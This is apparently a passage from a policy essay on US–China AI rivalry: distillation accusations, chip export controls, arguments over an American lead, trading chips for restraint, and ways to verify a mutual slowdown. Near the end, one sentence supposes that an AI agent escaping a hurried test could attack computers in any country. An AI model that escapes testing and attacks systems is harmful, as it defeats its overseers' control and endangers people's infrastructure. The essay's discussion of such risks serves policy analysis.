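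It seems more likely that Chinese developers use distillation to save time but could continue without it. MiniMax's M4, for instance, has broken published encryption schemes, which is hard to explain by copying alone. After American companies block the accounts they suspect of distillation, they could learn more by watching how fast Chinese models improve.

The accusations also make joint testing harder. Evaluating a model requires asking it thousands of difficult questions, and so does distilling it. An American company may therefore suspect even an honest Chinese evaluator of copying its model.

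### Chip controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but its policy has shifted. Around the beginning of 2026, Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China its powerful H200 chips in return for a 25% share for the American government, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over ‘crazy’ decision* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, called this "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". The United States tightened its chip restrictions again on 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

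Anthropic has supported strict chip controls for years. In Senate testimony, the company's Chhabra (2025) said that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools is the most important factor within US control in whether China closes the gap. The controls also help Anthropic commercially by holding back its Chinese competitors.

The controls give Beijing a reason to doubt American talk about safety. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told Castillo and Chan that each country wants to prevent the other from gaining a technological chokepoint over it. She asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to frontier computing power. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* goes further, arguing that the controls and the American habit of treating AI as a contest with one winner have impeded an international safety framework.

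The September talks in New York went ahead despite the chip controls and the distillation advisory, and an agreement on incident warnings followed. The controls are a much larger obstacle to a slowdown than to this kind of cooperation, because China would be promising to limit its own AI development while the United States was already restricting its access to chips.

### Do chip controls make Chinese models less safe?

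Several people at the Shanghai conference in July told Graylin that Chinese laboratories test less thoroughly because they are short of computing power. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that researchers may need a lot of computing power to study a model before release, and that some safeguards also use it while the model is running.

Companies with more chips did not score clearly better in the Future of Life Institute's safety index. If a shortage of chips were the main problem, they should have. Alibaba, which has one of China's largest cloud businesses, scored about the same as the much smaller Z.ai. Elon Musk's xAI, which has enormous data centres in the United States, scored lower than both. This suggests that management and regulation matter more than chips, though the test is imperfect because the index mostly measures what companies disclose.

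Staffing supports the same conclusion. If CMLKevin and Sun are right that the main Chinese developers each have at most ten people doing this work, those teams could not use thousands of extra chips well.

More chips might still help safety a little, but they would help capabilities much more. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 chips and uses 20 of them for safety work. If it gets another 1,000 and divides them the same way, safety work gains 20 chips and everything else gains 980. Someone who mainly wanted safer Chinese models could provide the 20 chips' worth of computing power directly to testers, for example by renting it to approved researchers for a named project. The American supplier could cut off researchers who used it for something else.

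The claim is therefore partly true but does little to justify looser controls. It would be more convincing if Chinese companies published how much computing power they use for safety tests and which tests they had to drop.

### Is an American lead a safety measure?

Amodei has made the opposite argument about chips. In an early 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he said that if the two countries are level, nothing stops either from racing ahead, whereas a country with a comfortable lead has time to stop and fix a problem. Anthropic has since argued that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028, and that this lead would help efforts to discuss safety with Chinese experts.

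The logic is sound but incomplete. A 16-month lead would give the leader twice as much time as an eight-month one, as the earlier calculation assumes, but a lead improves safety only if the leader uses that time to slow down. American companies have been months ahead since 2023, yet several have weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause. Anthropic blamed pressure from less careful developers, but some of those are American, and a lead over China doesn't reduce the pressure from them.

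A lead can make its holders more careful only if they are willing to give up some of it, and there are a few signs that companies will. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because it fell short of the company's safety standards, and Anthropic postponed training its next model by about two months. But Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the lead.

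A large lead could also frighten China. Political scientists call it a "security dilemma" when one country's defensive steps look aggressive to another, which then responds in kind. The essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* accuses Amodei of ignoring this problem. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report warning that if China's leaders thought American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before it was too late.

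Nobody can test that warning safely, but it matters for how Washington uses a lead. If American officials say publicly how they would use a lead to improve safety, and under what conditions they would share the benefits, China has somewhat less reason to treat every American advance as a threat. Bessent's remark that "nothing else would matter" if China won gives Chinese officials the opposite message.

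### Should safety be traded for chips?

Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests at the September summit. The United States could in principle offer them in return for Chinese restraint.

Amodei is against this, and Sheehan has said that American negotiators should walk away if China offers safety measures only in return for chips. Their case is strong for measures that China needs anyway. Chinese hospitals benefit when Chinese models refuse to help hackers, so the United States should not have to supply chips in return for those refusals. If it did, Beijing would have a reason to delay other safety measures until it could trade them for chips too. China could also break its promises after the chips were delivered, when they would be hard to take back.

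A mutual slowdown is different because China would have to let its companies fall short of what they could build, perhaps while they were still behind. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to use the threat of throttling China's progress to win a slowdown that binds both sides. On that view, chip controls are more useful for bargaining than as a permanent policy.

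This argument has a practical difficulty, because a threat works only if China believes that the United States will carry it out and will stop once China complies. Washington has loosened and tightened its controls within a single year, which makes both harder to believe. It also sold access to the H200 for a share of the revenue without asking for safety measures, so the United States no longer quite refuses on principle to bargain over chips.

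If the two governments made such a trade, it would be safer for the United States to offer rented computing power than chips. The American operator of a data centre in a third country could cut off Chinese customers if China broke the deal, and could see roughly how much computing each customer used. China would probably prefer to own the chips for the same reasons, and Amodei wants to restrict this kind of remote access. No one can yet check whether a country has slowed down, though, so neither government would know what it was getting from the deal.

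### How to check a slowdown

Training a frontier model takes a lot of hardware, which inspectors can look for. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in typical training. To reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in California's law and China's draft export controls, a developer would need about 32,000 of these chips running for three months.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the amount of computing in a training run. Checking the cap would involve several layers:

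- **Chip counts.** Few companies can make advanced AI chips, so their sales records are a good starting point. Smuggled chips would be missing from the count, and China would have to open the records of its own chipmakers, such as Huawei.
- **Data centre monitoring.** Satellites can see large buildings and their cooling equipment, and power companies know how much electricity each site uses. Neither shows whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.
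- **Inspection.** Inspectors or tamper-resistant devices could confirm what the chips are doing. This would close the gap that satellites leave, but it could also reveal trade secrets or military work.

The proposal would also ban some kinds of research, because a better training method can produce a stronger model without more chips. That ban would be far harder to verify than a cap on computing. The proposal acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information and that the proposed limits would be costly for industry and financial markets.

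A cruder agreement would be easier to check. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* suggests a US–Chinese limit on the electrical capacity of new data centres, in gigawatts. Each side could watch the other's construction from space without seeing any code. But the limit would not apply to existing data centres, and it would hold back ordinary uses of AI, such as translation, along with dangerous ones. It would also favour the United States, which has already built more.

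In the winner's prize game, inspections can make an agreement worthwhile even if they miss some violations. Suppose each side has a two-thirds chance of catching the other cheating early enough to start racing too. A side that cheats then has a two-thirds chance of getting 2 and a one-third chance of getting 5. That averages 3, which is less than the 4 it would get by keeping its word. The honest side is also better protected, because it averages about 1.3 when the other side cheats, instead of 0. With these numbers, slowing is worthwhile if the other side is at least 40% likely to slow too.

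No country has such a system today. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes Anthropic's idea of a slowdown as extremely complex arms control, since several laboratories in several countries would have to agree. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is more pessimistic about restraint between countries than within one, but notes that political will could change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world. If it did, governments could need a checking system much sooner than they could design one.

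### Steps that need no slowdown agreement

Several useful steps can start without a deal between Washington and Beijing. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and other American companies could do the same. The CAC could require Chinese developers to admit evaluators from a body such as Concordia or the Shanghai AI Lab. Neither country would have to let in the other's staff. The evaluators could compare methods publicly, and both governments would learn whether someone inside a company can tell when it is cutting corners on safety.

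Each government could also keep a register of its largest data centres to help enforce its own laws now, and the two sides could later exchange parts of their registers. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) suggests using the official dialogue to define urgent safety concerns and share research. At the Security Council, Amodei proposed starting with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, before building ways for governments to verify each other's commitments.

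The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* recommends borrowing methods from arms control that work when trust is low, and including the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks. Including these countries would take longer than reaching an agreement between two governments, but chips in a third country could otherwise make such an agreement easy to evade.

AI companies in both China and the West face pressure not to slow down alone. More than a thousand employees of frontier companies have described this pressure, and people at Chinese companies told CMLKevin and Sun that their employers consider delay too damaging. Haste on one side can also harm the other, because an agent that escapes from a hurried test can attack computers in any country.

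Cooperation has not followed, for two reasons. First, a country that slows down alone gives its rival time to catch up, and one that sells chips in exchange for a promise gives its rival the means to do so. Research on verification is the main exception, because it would help both sides without making either one's models more capable. Second, promises are hard to check. Satellites can already detect a new data centre, but neither government can tell what the other's companies are training inside it.
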